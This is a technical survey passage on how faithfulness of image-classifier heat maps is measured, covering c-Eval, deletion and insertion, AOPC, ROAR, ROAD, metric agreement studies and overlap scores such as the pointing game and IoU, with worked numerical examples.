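c-Eval measures whether the marked features are enough to secure the prediction by themselves, as the two headlights from the first section show. Suppose both headlights are on, each input has to stay between 0 and 1, and a classifier outputs "car" when $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ is at least 0.5. If the tester holds one headlight at 1, no change to the other can flip the label, so c-Eval is infinite for either headlight alone. In a second network, with the output $\min(i_1, i_2)$, dimming one headlight by slightly more than 0.5 flips the label whether or not the other is held fixed, so the ratio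 is 1. c-Eval therefore distinguishes two networks for which SHAP gave the same pair of numbers.

### A linear classifier with two features

Vu and colleagues support the score with an analysis of linear classifiers, for which the smallest change has an exact formula. For example, a linear classifier might have two features and two classes. Suppose its margin, the predicted class's score minus the other's, is 10, and the features have weights of 3 and 4 in that margin.

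If neither feature is fixed, the shortest change that brings the margin to zero alters both and has length $10/\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 2$. If the first feature is fixed, the second must change by $10/4 = 2.5$. If the second is fixed, the first must change by $10/3 \approx 3.33$. Dividing these by the unconstrained length of 2 gives ratios of 1.25 for the first feature and 1.67 for the second. c-Eval treats the second feature as more important because fixing it makes the label harder to change.

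The three lengths obey a rule that Vu and colleagues derive from the geometry of a right triangle:

$$\frac{1}{c(\emptyset)^2} = \frac{1}{c(e)^2} + \frac{1}{c(x \setminus e)^2},$$

where $x \setminus e$ is everything outside the explanation. In the example this is $0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09$. The rule holds for any two-class linear classifier, however many features it has, because each term is a sum of squared weights divided by the squared margin.

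In this simple case, the ratio therefore depends only on $s$, the share of the total squared weight that the explanation covers: $C(e) = 1/\sqrt{1-s}$. As a rough yardstick, a random fifth of the features would cover about a fifth of the squared weight and have a ratio of about 1.12. A ratio of 2 would mean that the explanation covers three-quarters of the squared weight.

With more than two classes, the rule can fail. If we add a third class with a margin of 11 and weights of 5 and 0, the smallest change with nothing fixed is still 2. But with the second feature fixed, the smallest change now leads to the third class and has length $11/5 = 2.2$, while the value for the first feature stays at 2.5. The two reciprocal squares now add up to 0.37 instead of 0.25, and the first feature becomes the more important one. This happens even though the first two classes are unchanged, because c-Eval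 measures the smallest change that reaches any other class. Vu and colleagues avoid this in their two-feature example by assuming that the same boundary remains the closest.

Vu and colleagues also use the rule to test whether real networks are approximately linear around a picture. They took a Grad-CAM explanation of an Inception-v3 prediction, varied its size, and measured $c(e)$ and $c(x \setminus e)$. Combining the two gave a value close to the measured $c(\emptyset)$. VGG19 and ResNet50 gave similar results on the same picture, and they say the rule holds for many pictures. They call the rule a necessary condition for near-linearity, so passing the test doesn't establish that a network is nearly linear.

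Even for a linear classifier, c-Eval can rank features differently from the methods it is used to evaluate. In the two-class case, suppose the two features have the values 2 and 1, so that the margin is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the margin by 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 4. With zero as the reference and replacement value, occlusion, LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT all give 6 and 4, so they rank the first feature higher. c-Eval and the plain gradient of the margin rank the second higher. For a two-class linear classifier, no explanation of a given size scores higher on c-Eval than the features with the largest absolute gradients. A method can therefore get a low score because it measures something else, even if it measures that correctly.

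### Searching for the smallest change

Deep networks have no such formula, so Vu and colleagues search for the smallest change with adversarial attacks, algorithms that look for small alterations that make a classifier change its answer. They block the attack from altering the features in the explanation. They regard the Carlini-Wagner attack as the best available. It minimises the size of the change together with a penalty for keeping the original label. They also use two faster gradient-based attacks (GSA and IGA). None of these attacks rules out a smaller change, so each gives only an upper bound on $c(e)$.

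In a demonstration, Vu and colleagues compared two maps of one photograph, which Inception-v3 labels "Bernese mountain dog". One was a LIME explanation covering about 10% of the pixels, and the other was a "dummy square" of the same size at the centre. The square is a control because its position doesn't depend on the network. The table shows the smallest changes each attack found.

| Attack | LIME explanation fixed | Central square fixed | LIME's lead |
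|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6297 | 0.6154 | 2.3% |
| GSA | 1.3120 | 1.2962 | 1.2% |
| IGA | 0.9804 | 0.9696 | 1.1% |

Vu and colleagues take LIME's higher score as a sign that c-Eval works, since an explanation should score higher than a dummy square drawn without looking at the network. LIME scores only slightly higher under all three attacks. Either its explanation of this prediction was hardly better than the square, or c-Eval can barely detect the difference.

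The fast attacks also find changes much larger than the smallest one. With the LIME explanation fixed, GSA's change is more than twice as large as Carlini-Wagner's. An error of this size wouldn't matter if it were the same for every explanation. Vu and colleagues report a strong correlation between the fast attacks and Carlini-Wagner over 30 explanations, but because those explanations vary in quality, the correlation doesn't guarantee the right order when two scores differ by only 1 or 2%.

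### The comparison on 700 images

Vu and colleagues explained VGG19's predictions on 700 Caltech-101 images, about 8% of the dataset. They divided each image into superpixels and, for each explanation method, added up the importance values of the pixels in each superpixel. They kept the superpixels with the highest totals, enough to cover roughly 20% of the image, and computed the ratio $C(e)$ once with GSA and once with IGA.

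They expected DeepLIFT to do worst, because the other three methods were designed for medium-sized or large images. They also expected SHAP to beat LIME, and Grad-CAM to do much better than it had on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, because Grad-CAM was designed for networks like VGG19. They report that the scores matched these expectations, and they call SHAP's scores exceptionally high. They plot the score distributions, on scales from 1 to 5 for GSA and from 1 to 2 for IGA, but do not print the averages, so readers cannot tell the exact gap between SHAP and LIME.

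Some of the gap between methods could come from the conversion to superpixels. Summing pixel values favours large superpixels and lets positive and negative values cancel. LIME scores whole superpixels directly, but DeepLIFT scores individual pixels, so cancellation can change which regions appear most important in its results.

A bigger weakness is that the 700-image comparison has no control map. Caltech-101 objects are mostly near the centre, so an obvious control would have been a central block covering 20% of the image. The dog photograph suggests that such a block might have come close to LIME. Without it, the experiment can show that SHAP's regions secure the label better than DeepLIFT's, but not how much of either score came from marking the middle of the picture.

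Vu and colleagues also don't state which pictures VGG19 was trained on. They cite the original VGG paper and don't mention any retraining, whereas for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, they say they used an adapted version of the network. They most likely used the standard VGG19, which was trained on ImageNet. If so, it can't have learned Caltech-101's own shortcuts, and its labels would be ImageNet's. For example, ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories don't include a human face, so the network would give a Caltech-101 portrait some other label, and c-Eval would score the explanation of that label.

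This isn't a fault in the score, which depends only on the label the network predicts, right or wrong. But it means the experiment used only the photographs from Caltech-101, not the outlines or the correct categories. If Vu and colleagues did retrain the network on Caltech-101, the same heat maps might show shortcuts peculiar to the dataset. The scores couldn't reveal this, because a region that contains a shortcut produces the label just as well as one that contains the object.

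### Agreement with an expected ranking

The main argument for c-Eval is that it ranks the methods in the expected order, which came partly from experiments with people. Vu and colleagues expected SHAP to beat LIME because SHAP generalises LIME and because Lundberg and Lee had supported SHAP with human-based experiments. They treat such earlier results as the correct ranking, yet in the same paper they criticise the field for evaluating most explanations through a small set of human-based experiments, which they say cannot guarantee quality in general. If people preferred SHAP's explanations because they looked right, a score that also ranks SHAP higher could be measuring plausibility.

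The DeepLIFT result has a similar problem. Vu and colleagues had no procedure for calibrating DeepLIFT's reference image for colour images, so they used it uncalibrated on Caltech-101, and they suggest that this may explain its low score. They also point out that DeepLIFT had not been designed or thoroughly tested for networks of this size. The low score might therefore be due to the method, the reference image or the kind of importance that c-Eval measures, and an experiment with one setting can't separate these explanations.

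Their remark about objects has to be read the same way. They observe that on Caltech-101 most explanations containing the "essential features of the predicted label" score highly. In the summary of the 2019 version, they go further and claim a theoretical link between the score and how much of the object an explanation covers. In the 2021 summary, they mention only the importance of features in linear and nearly linear classifiers, which is safer. If a network does use the object, holding the object fixed should make the network's label harder to change. But for the wolf-and-husky classifier, a good measure should give a high score to an explanation that leaves out the animal.

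Better support for c-Eval comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a good explanation. Using more random masks should make LIME's estimates more accurate. Vu and colleagues cut the dog photograph into 100 segments and ran LIME with 100, 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 masks. c-Eval rose with the number of masks and levelled off between 4,000 and 10,000, as it should if extra masks were removing noise. This is good evidence that c-Eval can detect a badly estimated explanation, although it comes from one photograph. It doesn't show that LIME estimates the right quantity, since c-Eval would also level off if LIME were precisely estimating the wrong one.

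The comparison on MNIST was larger, with eight methods, 1,000 images and two classifiers. c-Eval mostly agreed with the log-odds score, which Shrikumar and colleagues had introduced with DeepLIFT to measure how far erasing pixels shifts the classifier from one digit towards another. The two scores differed only in where they ranked DeepLIFT for the digits 4 and 8. In one example, SHAP marked the empty black area at the top of a 4, which the other methods missed. Filling that gap with white would turn the 4 into a 9, so the area is important even though it contains no ink. This is the study's clearest case of c-Eval giving a high score to an explanation that marks something a viewer might overlook, and it counts against the suspicion that the score only measures plausibility.

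Vu and colleagues expected the plain gradient to do poorly on MNIST, and they report that the scores agreed with earlier results. This is puzzling, because the gradient of the margin is the best possible explanation for a two-class linear classifier. The MNIST classifiers may be far from linear, or the gradient of a single class's score may be a bad guide to the margin because it leaves out the rival class. Caltech-101 would have been a good dataset to test these possibilities on, since VGG19 was one of the networks that passed the test for near-linearity, but the comparison there didn't include the plain gradient.

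Because c-Eval relies on adversarial attacks, it might also behave differently on networks trained to resist them. Vu and colleagues trained one ordinary MNIST classifier and two resistant ones, and scored LIME explanations of 4,000 images on each. The ordinary network's scores correlated with those of the resistant networks at 0.765 and 0.764, even though the explanations shared less than 75% of their features on average. If these scores are the raw distances, some of the correlation probably comes from digits whose classification is easy to change in any network, however good the explanation is.

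### Other work on Caltech-101

Caltech-101 has provided little evidence for comparing explanation methods. The main comparison of heat maps on this dataset is c-Eval's, which used 700 images, though others may exist. Few researchers have adopted the c-Eval score, and a university catalogue entry for *C-Eval* showed seven Scopus citations in early 2026. Zeiler and Fergus's results on Caltech-101 are classification accuracies, which don't measure the quality of their occlusion maps.

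*Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* (2025) scores text explanations on Caltech-101. It builds on a 2023 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, in which each image comes with a category and a rationale, a short text that gives a reason for the category. One of the benchmark's six datasets is a version of Caltech-101. Mao and colleagues had about seven rationales per category but assigned only one to each image. The 2025 study used an object detector, under human supervision, to find more rationales that apply to each image, and raised the average across the datasets to three per image.

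Accepting several answers is fairer to a model that gives a good reason other than the reference one. But the detector only checks that the feature is in the picture. If a model names a flamingo's long neck and the neck is visible, its answer can be accepted even if the model recognised the bird by its colour. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can give an acceptable reason, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

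Some newer studies test faithfulness on other datasets. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use six, including Oxford-IIIT Pet and Flowers 102, but not Caltech-101. They keep the part of an image whose importance values exceed a threshold, set the rest to a neutral value, and check whether the prediction stays the same. They choose the threshold on separate images so that the prediction should stay the same about 95% of the time. A good method needs to keep only a small part of the image.

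Their results look very different from c-Eval's. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, the superpixel version of the test kept an average of 95.5% of the image with Kernel SHAP, 58.9% with the plain gradient and 36.7% with FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict Shapley values. Kernel SHAP's figure has a standard deviation of 0.208, the largest possible for a share between 0 and 1 with this average. Only values of 0 or 1 can produce it, so the test must have kept either the whole image or nothing in almost every case. This doesn't necessarily mean that Kernel SHAP ranks regions badly, since a threshold shared between images may suit its values badly. Both tests measure whether the marked region is enough to preserve the prediction, yet a version of SHAP does very well on one and very badly on the other.

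Similar tests exist for models that produce their own explanations from named concepts, such as "striped", but these tests also use datasets other than Caltech-101. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses 100 ImageNet categories to study CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The method approximates CLIP's score by a sum of concept contributions. The test subtracts the largest contributions and measures how far the sum falls, which must equal the amount subtracted. If the contributions are 5, 3 and 1, removing the first lowers the total from 9 to 4, regardless of CLIP's own score. The test is therefore informative about CLIP only as far as the sum reproduces CLIP's scores.

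*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a stricter test on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. It classifies the pictures again after either keeping only the highest-ranked concepts or removing them. It then repeats this with an equal number of concepts drawn at random from those that supported the prediction. A similar control on Caltech-101 would have compared SHAP's superpixels with randomly chosen ones covering the same 20% of the image.

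## Tests that delete, insert or retrain on image regions

c-Eval holds the marked part of a picture fixed and changes the rest. In most perturbation tests, the tester does the opposite, altering the regions that the heat map ranks highest and recording how far the class score falls.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two best-known scores, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*. For deletion, the tester ranks the pixels from most to least important according to the heat map, then sets them to a constant value a few at a time, recording the probability of the predicted class after each step, until none of the image is left. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the heat map ranks the pixels that matter most to the classifier first, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small.

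For insertion, the tester starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, most important first. Here a large area is good.

An older score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop in the class score. Samek and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a version that makes the replacement explicit and amounts to

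$$\mathrm{AOPC} = s_0 - \frac{s_0 + s_1(q) + \dots + s_L(q)}{L+1}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the class score of the original image, $q$ is the rule for choosing replacement values, and $s_k(q)$ is the average score after $k$ of the $L$ removal steps, with the removed regions filled using $q$. Samek and colleagues also removed regions in the reverse order, starting with the least relevant, which should keep the score high for many steps. They proposed the area between the two curves as another measure and noted that it depends partly on how well the replacement removes information without adding spurious structure.

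An invented example shows how much $q$ can matter. Two heat maps, A and B, explain the same prediction, and the tester removes a third of the image at a time.

| Filling | Map | Nothing removed | 1/3 removed | 2/3 removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Grey | B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Blur | A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
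| Blur | B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

Each area is the mean of the averages of neighbouring pairs of scores. For map A with grey, these averages are 0.70, 0.35 and 0.15, and their mean is 0.40. Lower is better, so A has the better score with grey and B has the better score with blur. This could happen with a picture of a parrot if A ranks the broad patches of colour first and B ranks the fine feather texture first. Grey removes both, but blur removes the texture and leaves most of the colour.

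Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different filling for each score. For insertion they used a blurred canvas because it creates fewer sharp edges than a plain one, on which the classifier may mistake a restored oval region for a balloon. For deletion they used a constant filling because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and they wanted to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. A constant filling does produce a steeper curve, but some of the steepness may come from the added patch itself.

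The RISE paper's own explanation method, also called RISE, did best in its comparison. The method dims random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class score over the masks that left it visible. On ImageNet pictures classified by ResNet-50, RISE had the best (lowest) deletion score at 0.108, followed by LIME at 0.122, Grad-CAM at 0.123 and occlusion at 0.142. Insertion ranked the four in the same order, as did both scores on a second network. This agreement is encouraging, but the deletion test may favor RISE because both dim pixels to zero. The comparison also had no control map.

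*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The early images in a deletion test are close to the original photograph, while those in an insertion test are close to a blank or blurred canvas. According to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), these early steps have the most influence on both scores, which is why the paper prefers deletion. In its insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, occlusion scored below a random map in three of four comparisons.

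### Evidence from the network itself

These tests are useful because their evidence comes from the classifier being explained. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A heat map that highlights the road would score badly when compared with the car's outline, but it would do well on a deletion test because removing the road lowers the probability of "car". For the wolf-and-husky classifier, a map that highlights the snow should likewise score better than one that highlights the muzzle. The tests don't require annotated pictures, and they also work for wrong predictions.

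The main objection is that the altered images may be unlike anything the network was trained on. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) calls this a critical issue because the score can then change enormously even when the removed pixels had little relevance.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

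### Retraining after removal: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues concluded that testers should retrain the network after every removal. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), starts with a heat map for every training and test picture. The tester replaces the 10% of pixels ranked highest in each heat map with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The tester repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the explanation method is good, accuracy should fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three datasets, training five networks for each setting.

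The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random pixels. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph, and guided backpropagation blocks negative signals on the way back through the network. An edge detector that doesn't use the network was at least as good as these methods. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the photograph, didn't help, but two variants that use the square or the variance of those maps did far better than random.

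To show why retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset with 16 features. Only four carry information about the label, and all 16 contain shared noise. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in this order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

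But this example can also be used against ROAR. A linear model fitted to these data will generally give the 12 features some weight, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. On their own, the 12 features contain no information about the label, but the trained model's output depends on them. Removing them therefore makes its predictions worse, and a faithful explanation should include them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, so it no longer needs the other 12.

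ROAR therefore measures something other than faithfulness to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) describes AOPC as a measure of a particular model and ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. If the tester removes the snow from the wolf photographs, a new network can learn to recognise the muzzle and lose no accuracy. A map that correctly showed the old network's reliance on snow would then get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well.

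The shape of a heat map can also affect its ROAR score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. Its own method scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing the maps removed the difference, even though smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and its successor, ROAD.

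### Less conspicuous replacements: ROAD

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed regions. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the task of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, so the tester greys out that side of the image. The retrained network can then classify the image by finding the grey area, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good heat map a bad score.

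Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels were removed, and $x'$ the filled-in picture. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Rong and colleagues derive

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask's shape. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask is fully visible in the filled picture, and filling with a constant colour leaves the mask almost fully visible.

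Rong and colleagues then trained a network on masks from CIFAR-10 images, without any pixel values. With masks from one explanation method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This may help explain why the plain gradient and similar methods did worse than random pixels on ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class. Masks would probably reveal a lot about the class on Caltech-101, where objects of one category often share a pose and position.

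ROAD (RemOve And Debias) makes missing pixels harder to see by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.5 before the noise is added. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

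Rong and colleagues compared how eight explanation methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were removed first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant colour and retrained the classifier, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01. With the neighbour-based filling, it was 0.61. This filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

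The filling also changed how the methods ranked. When Rong and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods with the constant colour and the best with the neighbour-based filling. Hooker and colleagues used a constant colour when they found SmoothGrad no better than random pixels, so their result may be due as much to the colour as to SmoothGrad.

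### Agreement between tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested these metrics with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions on all 10,000 test pictures with the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the layers. They also used an edge detector as a control. To compute AOPC, they removed up to 100 of each picture's 1,024 pixels, one at a time.

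Gradient-times-input came first when the replacement was the average colour, but SHAP came first with random colours. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. They suggest two reasons for this. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing such areas does little harm. SHAP and gradient-times-input also give some pixels negative values, so the "least important" pixels in their maps are those that supposedly count against the class. On the roughly 1,600 pictures with a confidence of 0.8 or less, SHAP and gradient-times-input did better than a random order on this version of the test.

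Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to test whether AOPC ranks the methods in the same order for each picture. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. The highest value was 0.48 with the edge detector included and 0.37 without it. An average over 10,000 pictures can be very precise and still poorly predict which method will do best on the next picture. The results come from one network and one dataset, so Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong.

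Stassin, Englebert and colleagues found similar problems in a broader comparison, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They scored nine explanation methods on 14 metrics, six of which measure faithfulness, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a third. They also included three dummy maps: random values, an edge filter and a bright spot in the centre.

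No two of the six faithfulness scores correlated significantly on all the networks and datasets. Stassin and colleagues then compared black, white and two kinds of random value as replacements on ImageNet. For pixel flipping, another name for deletion, the rank correlation between some replacements was below 0.2. A score called selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, was much steadier, with correlations above 0.85. But selectivity and pixel flipping both ranked the random map highly for ResNet-50, so a score isn't necessarily valid because it is steady. None of the six scores consistently ranked all three dummy maps badly.

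Stassin and colleagues blame the test when a dummy map scores well, whereas Hooker and colleagues blamed the explanation methods when random pixels scored well. Either reading could be right, and the scores alone can't show which. Scattered random pixels may do well without retraining because they quickly make a picture unfamiliar to the network, which would be a fault in the test. But a bright spot in the centre could earn a good score because the network really does depend on that area, especially on Caltech-101, where the objects are centred. An explanation method should still have to beat the central spot, because otherwise its score is no evidence that it has found anything specific to the network.

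Not every study finds that the replacement matters. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used black pixels for their main experiments and report that the trends stayed the same with blur, uniform noise and other replacements. They tested ten methods on four kinds of network and three datasets, but they used new scores, partly designed to test why a network chose one class over another. They point out that deletion and insertion don't test this. For example, painting over a husky's legs may lower the probability of "husky" without showing why the network preferred it to another breed.

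### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested how such choices affect test results for a medical classifier. The classifier was a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and it was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. They removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of removing them: replacing them with an extreme black, an extreme white or the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking. Attention masking makes the transformer leave a patch out of its computation, so no replacement value is needed. A standard convolutional network can't do this because it needs a number for every pixel.

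The table gives deletion scores for two of the best methods, a weaker method and a random map. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
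| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. Their results only partly support this. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap places, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap under every replacement, so the swap could be due to chance. The replacement has a much clearer effect on whether the test can distinguish the methods. With black, the random map scores slightly better than HiResCAM and is only 0.009 behind the best method, compared with 0.176 behind with attention masking. A researcher who used only black might conclude that the heat maps were hardly better than random.

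The result also depends on whether a heat map is meant to explain one class or, as with plain attention weights, the whole scan. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's 0.512. They suggest that some of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from being given the class that the test will score. However, they also changed how the averaged maps handle negative gradients, which may account for part of the increase.

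### What a good score licenses

In the invented example, map A's area of 0.40 supports only the claim that this network's probability for this class falls faster when a tester paints the regions grey in A's order than in B's order. The blur result shows that the claim must specify grey. The claim is still useful because it concerns the network's behaviour and someone can check it by running the network again. It doesn't establish that A is more faithful in general. A ROAR score would instead support a claim about newly trained networks.

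A tester can support a broader claim by repeating the test with other replacements and in both removal orders. If map A still scores better, the result is less likely to depend on one kind of damage. The tester should also report confidence intervals, since a lead of 0.01 over a control map would be weak evidence for any heat map.

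## Measuring overlap between heat map and object

The result of a perturbation test depends on what replaces the removed region. Localisation measures avoid that choice because they leave the image unchanged and compare the heat map with the hand-drawn outline of the object. They need no further runs of the network once the heat map exists.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes the common way to measure overlap. Researchers apply a threshold to the heat map, so that each pixel is either included or excluded, and score the result against the object's mask as if the mask were the correct explanation.

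### Three scores

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game. The tester picks a category that is present in the picture, makes a heat map for it and finds the brightest point. If that point lies on an object of the category, it is a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for one category is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

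and the final score is the mean over categories. Zhang and colleagues also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the object, because some of the maps they compared were only 7 cells across and couldn't point any more precisely. *There and Back Again* (2020), a later comparison of explanation methods, used the same tolerance.

Only the brightest point counts, so a map can score a hit even if most of its brightness lies on the background. Selvaraju and colleagues objected that the game measures only precision. In their variant, the tester makes maps for the network's five most probable classes, and a map for a class that isn't in the picture counts as a hit if every point is below a threshold. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a variant that counts every point above a threshold. Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained relative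 of Grad-CAM, did better when the points above the threshold held less than 67% of a map's energy, and the paper's own method did better at 67% or more.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. If $M$ is the set of pixels in the object and $H$ the set of pixels where the heat map exceeds the threshold, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}.$$

The score is 1 only if the two regions are identical. It falls when the map misses part of the object or covers part of the background.

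Relevance mass accuracy needs no threshold. It is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p},$$

where $R_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$, with negative values left out. The score rewards a map for staying inside the outline, however little of the object it covers. It also depends on whose outline the tester uses. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which tests networks that answer questions about artificial scenes, reports mass accuracy once for the object in question and once for all the objects in the scene.

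Suppose one map covers the whole object plus an equal area of background, and another covers exactly half the object and nothing else. Both have an IoU of 0.5. If brightness is even across each map, the first has a mass accuracy of 0.5 and the second has 1. Mass accuracy therefore favors the second map, but Zhao and colleagues found that people accept maps that cover too much more readily than maps that cover too little.

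Results can differ just as much on real pictures. Zhang and colleagues' own method, excitation backprop, traces a class score back through the units that contributed most to it. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class", which leaves the more distinctive parts. With GoogleNet on PASCAL, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game and the plain version scored 79.3%.

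Zhang and colleagues then drew a box around the bright part of each map on ImageNet pictures and counted an error if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. They tuned the brightness threshold separately for each method. On this test, the contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. The contrastive version probably did worse because it highlights the most distinctive part of an animal, which is a good place to point, but a box around that part doesn't match the whole animal well.

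### A rectangle that ignores the network

An invented example shows how these scores work on a picture like those in Caltech-101. The picture is 300 by 200 pixels, and the object is an ellipse in the middle with half-axes of 110 and 70 pixels. The ellipse covers $\pi \times 110 \times 70 \approx 24{,}190$ pixels, or about 40% of the picture.

The first map is a rectangle of 150 by 100 pixels at the centre of the frame, evenly bright inside and dark outside. It lies wholly within the ellipse, since its corners satisfy

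$$\frac{75^2}{110^2} + \frac{50^2}{70^2} \approx 0.98 < 1.$$

All of its brightness is therefore on the object, and its IoU is $15{,}000 / 24{,}190 \approx 0.62$. The last map in the table is for a classifier that recognises the category only by a filled corner, like those in some of the minaret pictures. The map is faithful, so it is bright in a 20-by-20-pixel patch in that corner and dark everywhere else.

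| Map | Made from the network? | Pointing game | Mass accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred rectangle, 150 by 100 | No | Hit | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Centred rectangle, 195 by 124 | No | Hit | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| One pixel at the centre | No | Hit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Corner patch, 20 by 20 | Yes | Miss | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The corner map scores zero on every measure, even with the 15-pixel tolerance. A tester who chose the explanation with the best overlap would reject the only map that contains any information about the classifier.

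Most shortcuts are less extreme. If the classifier took 70% of its evidence from the object and 30% from the corner, a faithful map would have a mass accuracy of 0.7, which is still below that of both rectangles. Even a map of uniform brightness scores 0.4, because the object fills 40% of the frame.

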